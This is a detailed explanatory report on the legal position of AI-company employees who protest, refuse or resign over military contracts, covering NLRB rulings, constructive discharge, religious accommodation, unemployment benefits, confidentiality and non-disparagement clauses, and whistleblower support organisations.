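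The NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) concluded that the dismissals were lawful. The protest aimed to end the contracts, draw attention to Gaza and raise money for humanitarian relief, none of which would improve the employees' working conditions. The invitation linked to a campaign toolkit, which linked to a petition that included a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. The NLRB's lawyers thought this connection too indirect to make safety an aim of the protest itself.

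The lawyers also rejected an argument from the employees' side that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, and so reduce its profits and its employees' pay. Almost any business decision can affect pay in this way, so accepting the argument would have brought nearly every dispute about company policy within the act. They cited older decisions that treat attempts to change a company's direction or product as unprotected.

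The email only advises a regional office to dismiss the charge. Decker (2026), in *September 4, 2026*, notes that such advice is not binding but indicates how the general counsel will probably approach similar cases. This matters because employees cannot take a charge to the Board if the general counsel refuses to prosecute it. The lawyers applied a Board rule from a 2024 case about Home Depot, which says a protest can keep its protection even if working conditions are not its main aim. The general counsel wants the Board to abandon that rule, which would make protests with mixed aims even riskier.

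Another administration might take a different view, the employment lawyer Hugh Murray says in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*. An earlier case against Google supports him. Fortune (2021) reported that the NLRB was prosecuting the company over claims that it had fired employees for protesting against its work for US Customs and Border Protection. The case did not produce a ruling on whether such protests are protected. Google settled privately with one engineer, Laurence Berland, and later with the other four, according to Vice's *Google Settles With Four Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*.

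Employees can improve their chances of legal protection by making demands about their own jobs. They could demand the right to decline military projects without penalty or, at OpenAI, object to working inside military units. The demand has to be genuine. The NLRB's lawyers quoted a federal appeals court's warning against "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one".

Speaking up for other workers at the same company is much safer. Amazon fired two technology workers who had publicly supported its warehouse staff, and the NLRB's lawyers directed that a complaint be brought. Amazon settled in September 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* (2021).

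#### Google's dismissals after the 2024 sit-ins

On 16 April 2024, Google employees protested at offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel that Liguori later objected to. The sit-ins in New York and California lasted nearly ten hours, and police arrested nine people. Alba and Love (2024) reported that Google fired 28 employees the next day. The company later dismissed others.

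Google said it had punished employees for their conduct, not their opinions. A spokesperson told HR Dive that employees had occupied work spaces and made colleagues feel threatened and unsafe, and that the company had confirmed everyone it dismissed was "directly and definitively involved". The organisers, No Tech for Apartheid, replied that some of those dismissed had not directly taken part in the sit-ins. If so, Google's reason would not justify their dismissals, but they would still have to show that the law protected what they had done.

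According to Claims Journal, the workers complained to the NLRB on 29 April that Google had unfairly fired or suspended about 50 people, and argued that the protest was directly connected to their terms of work. The NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) records a charge filed that day by 11 individuals, alleging retaliation for concerted activity. In May 2026, more than two years after the sit-ins, the case was still open. The public docket listed only the charge, and there was no public ruling on whether Google had broken the law.

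The Microsoft advice and the choice of a sit-in both make the workers' case harder. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that an employer may dismiss strikers who seize its premises. The Board has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages inside a workplace, but an all-day occupation is hard to defend even when its aim is higher pay. In September 2026 the Board's Republican majority also dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

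### When a resignation counts as a dismissal

The leading California case on constructive discharge is *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994). The California Supreme Court held that a resignation counts as constructive discharge only if the employer deliberately created, or knowingly allowed, conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person in the employee's position would have felt compelled to resign.

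The test depends on how a reasonable person would react, so an employee's sincere conviction that the work is evil is not enough. The conditions must also normally be unusually bad or form a continuous pattern. A single poor review is not enough, and neither, by itself, is even a demotion with a pay cut. The court did suggest that one incident could suffice if it was grave enough, such as an ultimatum to commit a crime.

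Constructive discharge only makes the resignation count as a dismissal. The employee must then show that the dismissal was unlawful, for example because it punished a protected report. The brewery employee failed on this point too. He had complained that the company was breaking its own operating practices and its union agreements, and he referred only vaguely to federal "Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms laws".

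A resignation over a lawful military contract will rarely pass either stage. The contract usually doesn't change the engineer's desk, pay or duties, and thousands of her colleagues keep working under the same conditions. She would have a much stronger claim if her managers isolated her for months after she reported illegal surveillance, but that claim would be based on their treatment of her, not on the contract.

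### Religious objections

Employees who object on religious grounds have a right to accommodation that other objectors lack. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act both require employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), about a postal worker who would not work on Sundays, the US Supreme Court held that an employer claiming undue hardship under the federal law must show a substantial burden on its business. California law defines undue hardship as significant difficulty or expense.

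The employee does not have to belong to a church. Federal rules also treat moral beliefs as religious if she holds them with the strength of traditional religious views, a standard that comes from court cases about conscientious objectors to the military draft. A lifelong pacifist might qualify, but a person who objects to this President, or to the wording of one contract, probably has a political opinion rather than a religious belief.

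California's courts have been stricter about secular convictions. In *Friedman v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2002), a vegan computer contractor lost a job for refusing a vaccine grown in chicken embryos. The Court of Appeal accepted that his ethical belief was sincere but held that veganism as he described it was not a religious creed.

An employee who wants an accommodation should ask for one and explain the conflict, because the employer has no duty to accommodate a conflict it does not know about. The employer can choose any reasonable solution, even if she prefers another. If she works on software built only for the Pentagon, a company as large as Google can probably move her to another team.

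The request is harder to meet if she works on the general-purpose model that the Pentagon also uses. She could ask to move to a product the military does not buy. But if her faith forbids any contribution to the company's military work, the only complete solution might be for the company to give up its military contracts, and no court is likely to require that.

### Unemployment benefits

California pays unemployment benefits to people who leave a job with "good cause", which can include reasons of conscience. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981, available on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court set the minimum that states must offer religious objectors.

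Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at a foundry in Indiana. When the foundry closed, his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. All the other departments also made weapons, so he asked to be laid off. The company refused, he quit, and Indiana denied him unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court held that the state had violated his freedom of religion by making him choose between his faith and the benefits.

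Indiana had noted that another Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with making turrets. The court replied that judges are "not arbiters of scriptural interpretation". It also found it irrelevant that Thomas was willing to make steel that might end up in a weapon. But the court limited the constitutional protection to beliefs rooted in religion.

California's rules go further and include ethical and philosophical objections. California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 90*, guidance from the state's Employment Development Department, sets out the main conditions:

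- The objection is sincere and not a way of avoiding work.
- The employee looked for another solution before leaving, such as a transfer, if this was feasible.
- The work has a direct connection to the belief, not an incidental one.
- The employee did not know about the objectionable work when she was hired, or she formed the belief later.

The last condition is easier to meet for people who joined Google or OpenAI while those companies still limited military work. Someone who joined Google in the summer of 2026, after newspapers reported the classified contract, would find it hard to say that the work surprised her.

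The direct connection requirement is the hardest condition for most AI staff to meet. California EDD interviewers ask whether the employee objected to her own job or only to its "end result". An engineer who adapts a model for targeting resembles Thomas at the turret line, while one who improves the same model's grammar is more like Thomas at the foundry, where he had been content to work. Interviewers also ask whether the employee had more than one reason for leaving and whether she is now avoiding the kind of work she left. Alex Turner's answers would be mixed, since he had more than one reason for leaving but turned down an approach from OpenAI.

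Such cases are hard to predict because, as the department acknowledges, no precedent decision by California's courts or its appeals board directly addresses when an ethical belief is a genuine conscientious objection. Unemployment benefits are also small for this industry. CalChamber's *Making an Unemployment Insurance Claim* gives a maximum of $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total.

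### One engineer's refusal, letter and resignation

Suppose an engineer joined an AI company in San Francisco in 2023, when it did no military work. In March 2026 her manager asks her to retrain a model so that it declines fewer requests from the Pentagon. The work is lawful. She is not religious, but she thinks software should not help choose whom to kill.

If an employee refuses a task on grounds of conscience and asks for a different one, the company may dismiss her. She would probably have no claim, because both section 1102.5(c) and the tort in *Tameny* require a breach of law. Refusing together with two colleagues would not help much, because the NLRB generally does not protect employees who stay at work and draw their pay while rejecting part of their duties. A complete walkout is a more accepted form of protest, but it would still need an aim connected to their working conditions.

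In April she signs a public letter urging her company to turn down military contracts and Congress to ban AI targeting. If the company dismisses her for signing, she has a reasonable claim under sections 1101 and 1102, mainly because of the appeal to Congress. Federal labour law would add little unless the letter also asked for something like a right to decline military projects. The company would probably say that it dismissed her for refusing the assignment in March, which was not protected, and that would make her claim harder to win.

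Instead, the company keeps her and in May moves her to a team that works on medical software, at the same pay. In June she resigns because she no longer wants to work for a military supplier. She cannot show constructive discharge, since a reasonable person would not find the new job intolerable. She may apply for unemployment benefits, and it helps that she joined before the military work began and asked for another task. But her last job had no direct connection to weapons, so the department could well refuse. She would have had a stronger claim if the company had rejected her request in March and she had resigned then.

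## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements: what employees may say in public

An employer can still sue an engineer who resigns over a military contract and then criticises it. The lawsuit would normally be based on written promises she made when she joined or left. Courts enforce these promises unless a rule forbids it, so what she may say in public depends first on what she signed.

### How the contracts work

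AI companies commonly have new staff sign a confidentiality agreement. It typically covers non-public information such as code, research results, plans and customer terms, and it continues after the job ends. It does not usually cover an employee's opinions or public facts. Courts can reject an agreement that goes much further. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), the California Court of Appeal refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have permanently barred a securities trader from his profession.

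A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, and a true statement can break it even though truth is a defence to defamation. The clause may be in the employment contract or in a separation agreement, which an employee signs on leaving, usually in return for severance pay. She can refuse a separation agreement if she is willing to forgo the money, but it is harder to refuse a clause in the employment contract because the job depends on it.

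Equity also gives the company leverage over employees. AI labs pay researchers partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs in instalments, often over four years. Employees who leave early lose the unvested part, so they have a reason not to anger the company while they work there. Vested equity already belongs to the employee, so the company normally could not offer it in exchange for silence. But if the company is private, the employee may need its cooperation to sell the shares.

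### OpenAI's exit papers in 2024

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's separation agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage from Piper's article reproduced by Willison (2024). Bullock and Arnold note that the terms would have covered criticism based entirely on public facts.

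AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) summarises Piper's second article, which called the threat to vested equity fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. In two cases that Piper examined, people had only seven days to decide before the offer expired.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. He had no good way to know whether OpenAI would carry out its threat to take the equity, and anyone who had signed could not warn him about the terms without breaking them.

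OpenAI retreated within days of the first article. Altman wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. Leaked documents then showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing such terms, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. The signatures don't prove that he knew, since people sign documents they have not read closely, but they make his ignorance harder to excuse.

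OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Kokotajlo kept his equity. The release did not cancel the confidentiality agreements, and Neowin quotes a former employee who said that papers he signed when he joined still limited what he could say.

#### The "Right to Warn" letter

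On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

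1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns publicly too, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

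The fourth principle is the most demanding because a company that adopted it would have to tolerate the publication of some of its secrets. A company could reasonably object that employees would then decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. SB 53 has made part of the second principle law by requiring the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel.

The letter was about "risk-related" concerns, a term that fits some objections to military contracts better than others. It plainly covers Turner's warning that nobody trained to detect deception would be monitoring Gemini on a sealed network, but it may not cover a pacifist's objection to a model that works as intended.

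### Google DeepMind's lifetime clauses in 2026

Two years later, the same kind of clause caused a dispute at Google. After Liguori told the BBC in October 2026 that she had decided to ignore her lifetime clause, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Many had signed it as a condition of getting the job.

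The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November, after examining one contract and interviewing two employees. IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) notes that both spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. It is not known how many people the clause binds, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), or whether Google's staff in California signed anything similar.

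Google promised not to enforce the clause against former staff and said that its contracts for new hires no longer extend the restriction beyond their employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reprinted a spokesperson's statement that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". But IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that existing contracts remained unchanged, and the employees want Google to amend those too.

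Google's assurance gives former employees some protection, because under English law a company that promises not to enforce a term may be unable to break that promise to someone who has relied on it. But the company can often withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, and Liguori spoke out before Google made it, so not in reliance on it. The promise also covers only former employees, so staff who criticise the Pentagon contract while still working at DeepMind could face discipline. OpenAI went further in 2024, when it formally released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement terms, though Google, unlike OpenAI, is not reported to have threatened anyone's vested shares.

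An employee told The Washington Post that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google may simply have left old wording in place, but the effect on a cautious researcher is much the same. Bullock and Arnold say of secrecy agreements in general that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose.

Liguori was more hopeful. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she said that people's perception of the boundaries differs from "the real boundaries", and that even one person who breaks the rules makes a difference. Her own case supports her, since Google gave way. But she was publishing opinions, and suing a new mother for criticising military AI would have embarrassed the company. Someone who published Gemini's source code would face legal consequences.

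### What the law removes from these contracts

British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure, and section 1102.5 and SB 53 do much the same for certain reports in California. Four other rules restrict what a company can put in a contract or enforce. Two let employees speak to anyone, and the other two protect confidential communications with officials.

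| Rule | What it protects | Who may hear it | Does it cover criticism of a lawful military contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 232.5 | Information about the employer's working conditions | Anyone | Only the parts that concern working conditions |
| California Government Code, section 12964.5 | Information about unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), federal trade-secret immunity | Trade secrets that help to report a suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers in confidence, or a court under seal | No |
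| SEC rule 21F-17 | Communication about a possible breach of securities law | SEC staff | No |

#### Working conditions

Section 232.5 bars employers from making employees promise not to disclose information about working conditions, and from punishing employees who disclose it. It does not allow employees to reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information.

The section does not define "working conditions." An OpenAI engineer could probably tell a newspaper that managers were pressing her team to work inside military units, because that concerns where and how people work. She would have a weaker case if she said only that the Pentagon should not have the model. A DeepMind-style complaint that managers deleted posts about a contract falls in between.

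Employees in California sued Google under this section, claiming that its confidentiality rules were so broad that they prevented staff from discussing their working conditions and reporting wrongdoing. Google argued that federal labour law displaced these claims, but in *Doe v. Google* (2020) the Court of Appeal let them go ahead. Google later agreed to pay $27 million to settle the case, so no court decided how far the section reaches.

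#### Unlawful acts at work

Section 12964.5 applies both to separation agreements and to documents an employee must sign to get or keep a job. A non-disparagement clause in either must state that she may discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". A company must also tell a departing employee that she may consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, and give her at least five business days to do so. The seven-day deadlines OpenAI set in 2024 could have narrowly met the five-day minimum.

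The section is unusual because it does not limit whom an employee may tell. If an engineer reasonably believes that her managers illegally falsified test results they sent to the Pentagon, a non-disparagement clause could not stop her from telling a journalist. Section 1102.5, however, would not protect her from retaliation for doing so. It is less clear that she could describe a crime the military committed with the lab's model, because that crime would not have happened in her workplace.

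The section gives little protection to most of the 2026 objectors. A company can comply by adding the required sentence, and the rest of the clause may still forbid a former employee from saying that a lawful contract is immoral.

#### Trade secrets and the securities regulator

Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, so in this respect it is broader than section 1102.5 or SB 53. It does not protect a person who posts the same secret online, however serious the violation.

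Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action that impedes someone from telling SEC staff about a possible violation, including a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced it in 2015 against KBR, an engineering company and military contractor. KBR had warned witnesses in its internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody the warning had silenced, but KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty. A clause can therefore violate this rule even if the company never enforces it.

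In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under the same rule. They alleged that its agreements had required staff to give up any whistleblower reward and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC is not known to have taken action.

None of the four rules clearly protects a public statement that a lawful military contract is wrong, but that does not make the statement illegal. A former employee who never signed a non-disparagement clause needs no special protection to give her opinion, because the company has no promise to enforce.

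### What a departing researcher might publish

If a researcher leaves a California AI company after signing a confidentiality agreement but no non-disparagement clause, she would run the least risk by publishing her own opinion of the military contract. Kalinowski did this when she wrote that OpenAI had announced its deal too soon, and Liguori did it when she published the resignation letter she had sent to colleagues. False statements of fact could still be defamatory.

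California also lets someone whose employer sues her over a statement on a public issue ask the judge to dismiss the case early. The company must then show that it has a realistic chance of winning, and if it can't, it pays her legal fees. But the California Supreme Court warned in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002) that a person who has validly agreed not to speak may lose this protection. If the researcher had signed a lifetime non-disparagement clause, the clause would forbid her opinion, and a neutral account of public facts would be safer.

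Repeating public facts adds little risk under a confidentiality agreement. An employee can quote the extracts OpenAI published from its contract, or the papers that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. Adding unpublished details is riskier. OpenAI denies that its signed contract contains the phrase "minimal refusal rates". If a former employee who had seen the contract told a reporter that the phrase was there, she would be revealing something new, even though the dispute was public. People with security clearances face stricter rules, because information stays classified even after the press reports it.

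Internal messages are riskier to publish, and Turner handled them carefully in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He published several messages he had written himself, including his email to three chief executives, but never quoted anyone else's private words without permission. Because he had described his petition to Dean as "not public", he quoted only parts that The New York Times had already printed. He was keeping a promise to his colleagues as well as limiting his legal risk.

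Employees who publish messages they wrote themselves may still reveal the company's confidential plans. Turner's emails reduced that risk by arguing mostly from news reports, though he also quoted internal material, an official reassurance from management about "API access". Recordings are riskier still, because California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without every participant's consent.

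He writes that his caution led him to leave out material that would have supported his argument, and he asks readers to bear in mind that they cannot check his descriptions of private conversations. A researcher who publishes less is safer, but her former employer can more easily deny what she says.

Quoting from an unpublished contract is a bad choice for most employees who leave. The contract is usually one of the company's commercial secrets, the customer may have its own secrecy terms, and parts may be classified. Turner took his quotations from press reports about Google's deal, and he removed Google's name from the Framework before publishing it.

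Technical secrets, such as model weights, source code and unpublished training methods, carry the greatest risk. Publication could destroy a secret's value, so the company could ask a court for an immediate order and then for damages. The court can increase the damages to up to three times the original amount if the employee acted wilfully and maliciously. The main federal crime of trade-secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically. An employee who publishes secrets in protest might lack that intent, but the company could still sue her. She would seldom need to reveal such material, because an argument about whether Google should sell Gemini to the Pentagon does not depend on how Google trained it.

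### What the labs have published about raising concerns

If a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, an employee can read how it says it will treat her before she raises a concern, without alerting anyone by asking. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among those that had not. SB 53 does not require large developers to publish the detailed rules of their reporting channels.

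OpenAI released its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. Google publishes a general code of conduct that encourages employees to speak up and prohibits retaliation for reporting possible violations. The code is useful to employees who suspect a breach of law or company policy, but it doesn't explain how the company handles concerns about AI safety.

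Anthropic made the clearest promise about public criticism. It had used non-disparagement clauses in some separation agreements, and in July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how it manages severe risks, it promised not to use such clauses in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to make people conceal that a clause existed. This comes close to the first principle of the "Right to Warn" letter. The promise would help someone who thinks a model is too unreliable to choose targets, but it might not help someone who objects to using even a reliable model for that purpose.

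It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a company follows its policy against retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. If OpenAI dismissed her for speaking up, it broke its published policy, but the policy gives outsiders no way to find out.

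## Organisations that advise AI employees, and how they work

Several non-profit organisations advise AI staff, mostly free of charge. An employee who isn't sure her company will honour its whistleblowing policy can consult one before she raises a concern. Some employ lawyers and some pay costs, but not all will take a case in which nobody has broken the law.

### "Third Opinion": consulting experts without revealing secrets

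The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is for people who don't yet know whether they have anything to report. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, two former technology entrepreneurs, have run it since 2024, originally under the name OAISIS. AIWI is a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German non-profit that supports whistleblowers.

Its question service is called Third Opinion. AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains it with the example of Tom, who works at an invented AI lab and notices that the lab does not publish the tests it runs on its models. He doesn't know if this is normal, and he could reveal something confidential by asking an outside researcher directly. He would go through these steps:

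1. Tom writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify him or his employer. AIWI suggests imagining that a well-informed colleague reads it and tries to guess who sent it.
2. He submits the question from a private computer through Tor, a network that hides where a user is. He has to log in again to look for replies, because AIWI keeps no email address for him.
3. AIWI's staff talk to him on an anonymous call and help him improve the question. Instead of asking whether his lab should publish its tests, he asks what should determine whether any lab publishes them, and what the leading labs have done.
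4. Tom and AIWI choose independent experts. AIWI shows them the question only after they accept its confidentiality terms.
5. AIWI passes on the answers, which can take several weeks, and relays any follow-up questions.
6. Tom can stop there, or AIWI can introduce him to an organisation that has lawyers. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

The experts may draw on the question in their own research, but they may not reveal where it came from. They must not advise anyone to break a contract. AIWI does not promise that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

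The method suits questions that have a general answer. For example, an engineer could ask what error rate would be acceptable in a model that identifies vehicles from the air. The method works less well when the facts reveal the employer. Only a few companies supply large language models to the Pentagon's classified networks, so a question about an unusual contract clause might identify one of them.

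AIWI also asks that the concern not already be public, which seems to rule out asking whether Google should have accepted "any lawful use" terms. But its list of topics includes "government contract ethics", so a question about an undisclosed part of such a contract could qualify.

Legal privilege, which keeps confidential what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice, does not cover conversations with AIWI. *Launching Third Opinion*, the announcement of the service, acknowledges that a court could force AIWI to hand over conversations it has not deleted. Users are therefore protected mainly by never sending anything sensitive. AIWI also helps people choose a support organisation, and its *Contact Hub*, a directory of these organisations, tells them not to describe their concern at all when they ask for this help.

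### Organisations with lawyers

#### Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) in 2024. Its lawyers give free, privileged advice, and its defence fund pays legal costs for AI safety whistleblowers. According to AIWI's *LASST*, the fund can pay for outside lawyers, court fees, technical consultants and responses to subpoenas (legal orders to give evidence). It doesn't pay for living expenses, therapy, security or publicity.

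The fund is open to contractors as well as current and former employees, so it covers people whom SB 53 leaves out. It can also help relatives and journalists who support a whistleblower. The legal issue must arise in the United States, but whistleblowers don't have to show financial need. LASST prefers to pay after the applicant has incurred the cost.

It is unclear whether the fund is still operating. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, marked it "Inactive" in April 2026, but AIWI still listed it in July. An applicant should ask whether it is active before relying on it.

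#### Psst.org

Psst.org tries to help people who have only partial evidence of possible wrongdoing. For example, an engineer might see one email suggesting that her managers gave the Pentagon misleading test results. The email proves little by itself, and she may not want to be the first to complain.

An AI employee can describe what she knows in the Psst Safe, an online deposit box that encrypts her message on her own device. Psst says that only the company's name and her area of work stay unencrypted, so that its lawyers can look for related deposits. She can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, or only if someone else reports something similar. If a colleague does, a lawyer decrypts both messages, checks that they match and contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they later decide to act together.

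The Safe becomes more useful as more people use it. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst and a lawyer licensed in California, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that 55 employees had used a test version in the first year. With so few deposits spread across many employers, most people would probably wait a long time for a match. One depositor was Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, who later sued Meta over alleged security flaws.

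Gibson has to read the deposits herself to confirm a match. She told TIME that she would like software to do this, so that no lawyer sees a deposit unless someone else has raised a similar concern.

Psst can also prepare clients for interviews and introduce them to reporters. Amber Scorah, another co-founder, told Columbia Journalism Review that Psst chooses journalists who specialise in the subject and brings them a more developed story than an ordinary tip.

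Psst accepts technology workers from any country. AIWI's *Psst.org* lists legal fees, living expenses, security and mental health care among the costs Psst can cover. However, according to its own FAQ, Psst is still raising money for its longer-term legal defence fund.

#### The Signals Network

Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded The Signals Network in 2017 to support people who give information to the public, often through the press. It offers legal advice, counselling, security, media training and help finding a new job, all free. Its protection fund can pay for outside lawyers and short-term living expenses. AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* lists a processing time of one to two days for applications.

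The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) counts 556 requests for help in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total. The organisation supported 79 people, 78 of them anonymously. According to its *Whistleblowers & AI* (2026), technology and AI made up 11% of its cases, which would be about nine people.

#### Whistleblower Aid

Whistleblower Aid is a law office that John Tye, a former State Department official, and the lawyer Mark Zaid founded in 2017. It represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. About half of its cases involve technology companies. It works for free, except that it takes a small share of any award from the SEC.

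Whistleblower Aid's lawyers know the rules on classified information, so it is an obvious choice for someone who suspects a crime in a military programme. But it tells people never to send it classified material, as Wikipedia's *Whistleblower Aid* notes. AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid* lists licences in Washington, D.C., Maryland, New York and Connecticut, so the organisation would normally need a California lawyer's help to bring a claim under section 1102.5.

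AIWI's profile says Whistleblower Aid gives no financial support, but Whistleblower Aid's *Our Services* mentions temporary help with rent or mortgage payments in some cases.

#### Government Accountability Project and WHISPeR

The Government Accountability Project has helped more than 8,000 whistleblowers over four decades. It charges greatly reduced rates and takes some cases for free. It has a national security team and, according to its own *National Security* (2025), helped to win legal protection for employees of defence contractors. That experience could help someone considering a complaint under section 4701.

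WHISPeR, a programme led by the lawyer Jesselyn Radack, represents national security whistleblowers and people suspected of leaking to the press, free of charge. Its clients have included Edward Snowden. AIWI lists the programme as an option for people in intelligence and law enforcement agencies. An AI engineer would most likely need it if the government suspected her of disclosing secrets.

| | Legal advice | Money | Press contact | Classified matters |
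|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | No; refers people to lawyers | No; helps them find grants | No | No |
| LASST | Yes, free | Legal costs only | Legal advice on going public, but no publicity work | Accepts nothing classified in a first message |
| Psst | Yes, first consultation free | Legal and personal costs, case by case | Yes | Accepts nothing classified in a first message |
| The Signals Network | Yes, free | Legal and personal costs, case by case | Yes | Not a stated speciality |
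| Whistleblower Aid | Yes, free apart from a share of SEC awards | Little or none | Yes | Yes, but clients must not send classified material |
| Government Accountability Project | Yes, free or at reduced rates | No grants listed | Yes, in some cases | Yes, has a national security team |
| WHISPeR | Yes, free | No grants listed | Yes | Yes, its main field |

### The first conversation with a lawyer

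Lawyers at all of these organisations except AIWI can offer privileged conversations, but an employee should check when the privilege begins. The Government Accountability Project says that privilege covers people who are only applying for its help, and it has defeated two subpoenas that would have made it reveal names. The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* distinguishes legal advice, which is privileged, from other communications, which the organisation promises to keep confidential. A court can override a promise of confidentiality more easily than privilege. The Signals Network also warns that it does not represent anyone until they have signed an agreement with it.

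The Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide, quotes the whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman as saying that attorney-client privilege does not apply to a meeting that includes someone the lawyer is not representing in the same matter. An engineer who brings a sympathetic colleague could therefore lose the privilege unless the lawyer represents both of them.

The handbook also says that talking to a lawyer does not breach a non-disclosure agreement. That is generally right for someone seeking advice about her own position. But seeking advice doesn't entitle her to copy company files, and she may not give classified information to a lawyer without clearance. Privilege protects only her conversation with the lawyer, so if the case goes to court, the company can still ask her what she saw at work.

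With the consent of a person who used Third Opinion, AIWI can introduce the experts to that person's lawyer, who may be able to consult them under privilege. AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* says that most insiders seek support "(far) too late".

The Signals Network also passes on a warning from Dave Jochnowitz, an employment lawyer, that clients who use AI tools to write their emails and case summaries could harm themselves legally by entering sensitive details. Staff at AI labs have another reason for caution, because the chatbot may belong to their employer. AIWI suggests using a model that runs on the person's own computer. Such a model can also disguise the person's writing style.

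### Limited money, donors and the choice of cases

AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* puts the usual legal fees for a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000. The Signals Network budgeted $105,000 for its entire protection programme in the year to June 2026, excluding staff and consultants, which is too little to cover one case at the top of that range. It says that its fund came under pressure in 2025 and that an appeal to supporters kept it going.

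Some lawyers take cases in return for a share of any money recovered. In a False Claims Act case, for example, the lawyer takes part of the whistleblower's reward. An employee who objects to a lawful military contract has no such recovery to share, so she cannot expect a lawyer to take her case on these terms.

All the organisations choose their cases. The Signals Network supported about one in seven of the people who asked it for help, though some of the others may have needed a different kind. It says it gave priority to people in immediate need and warns that nobody can count on its support in advance. An organisation that also campaigns may prefer cases that make a good story. Psst openly aims for the greatest possible impact, but it says clients are "in the driver's seat" and can withdraw at any point.

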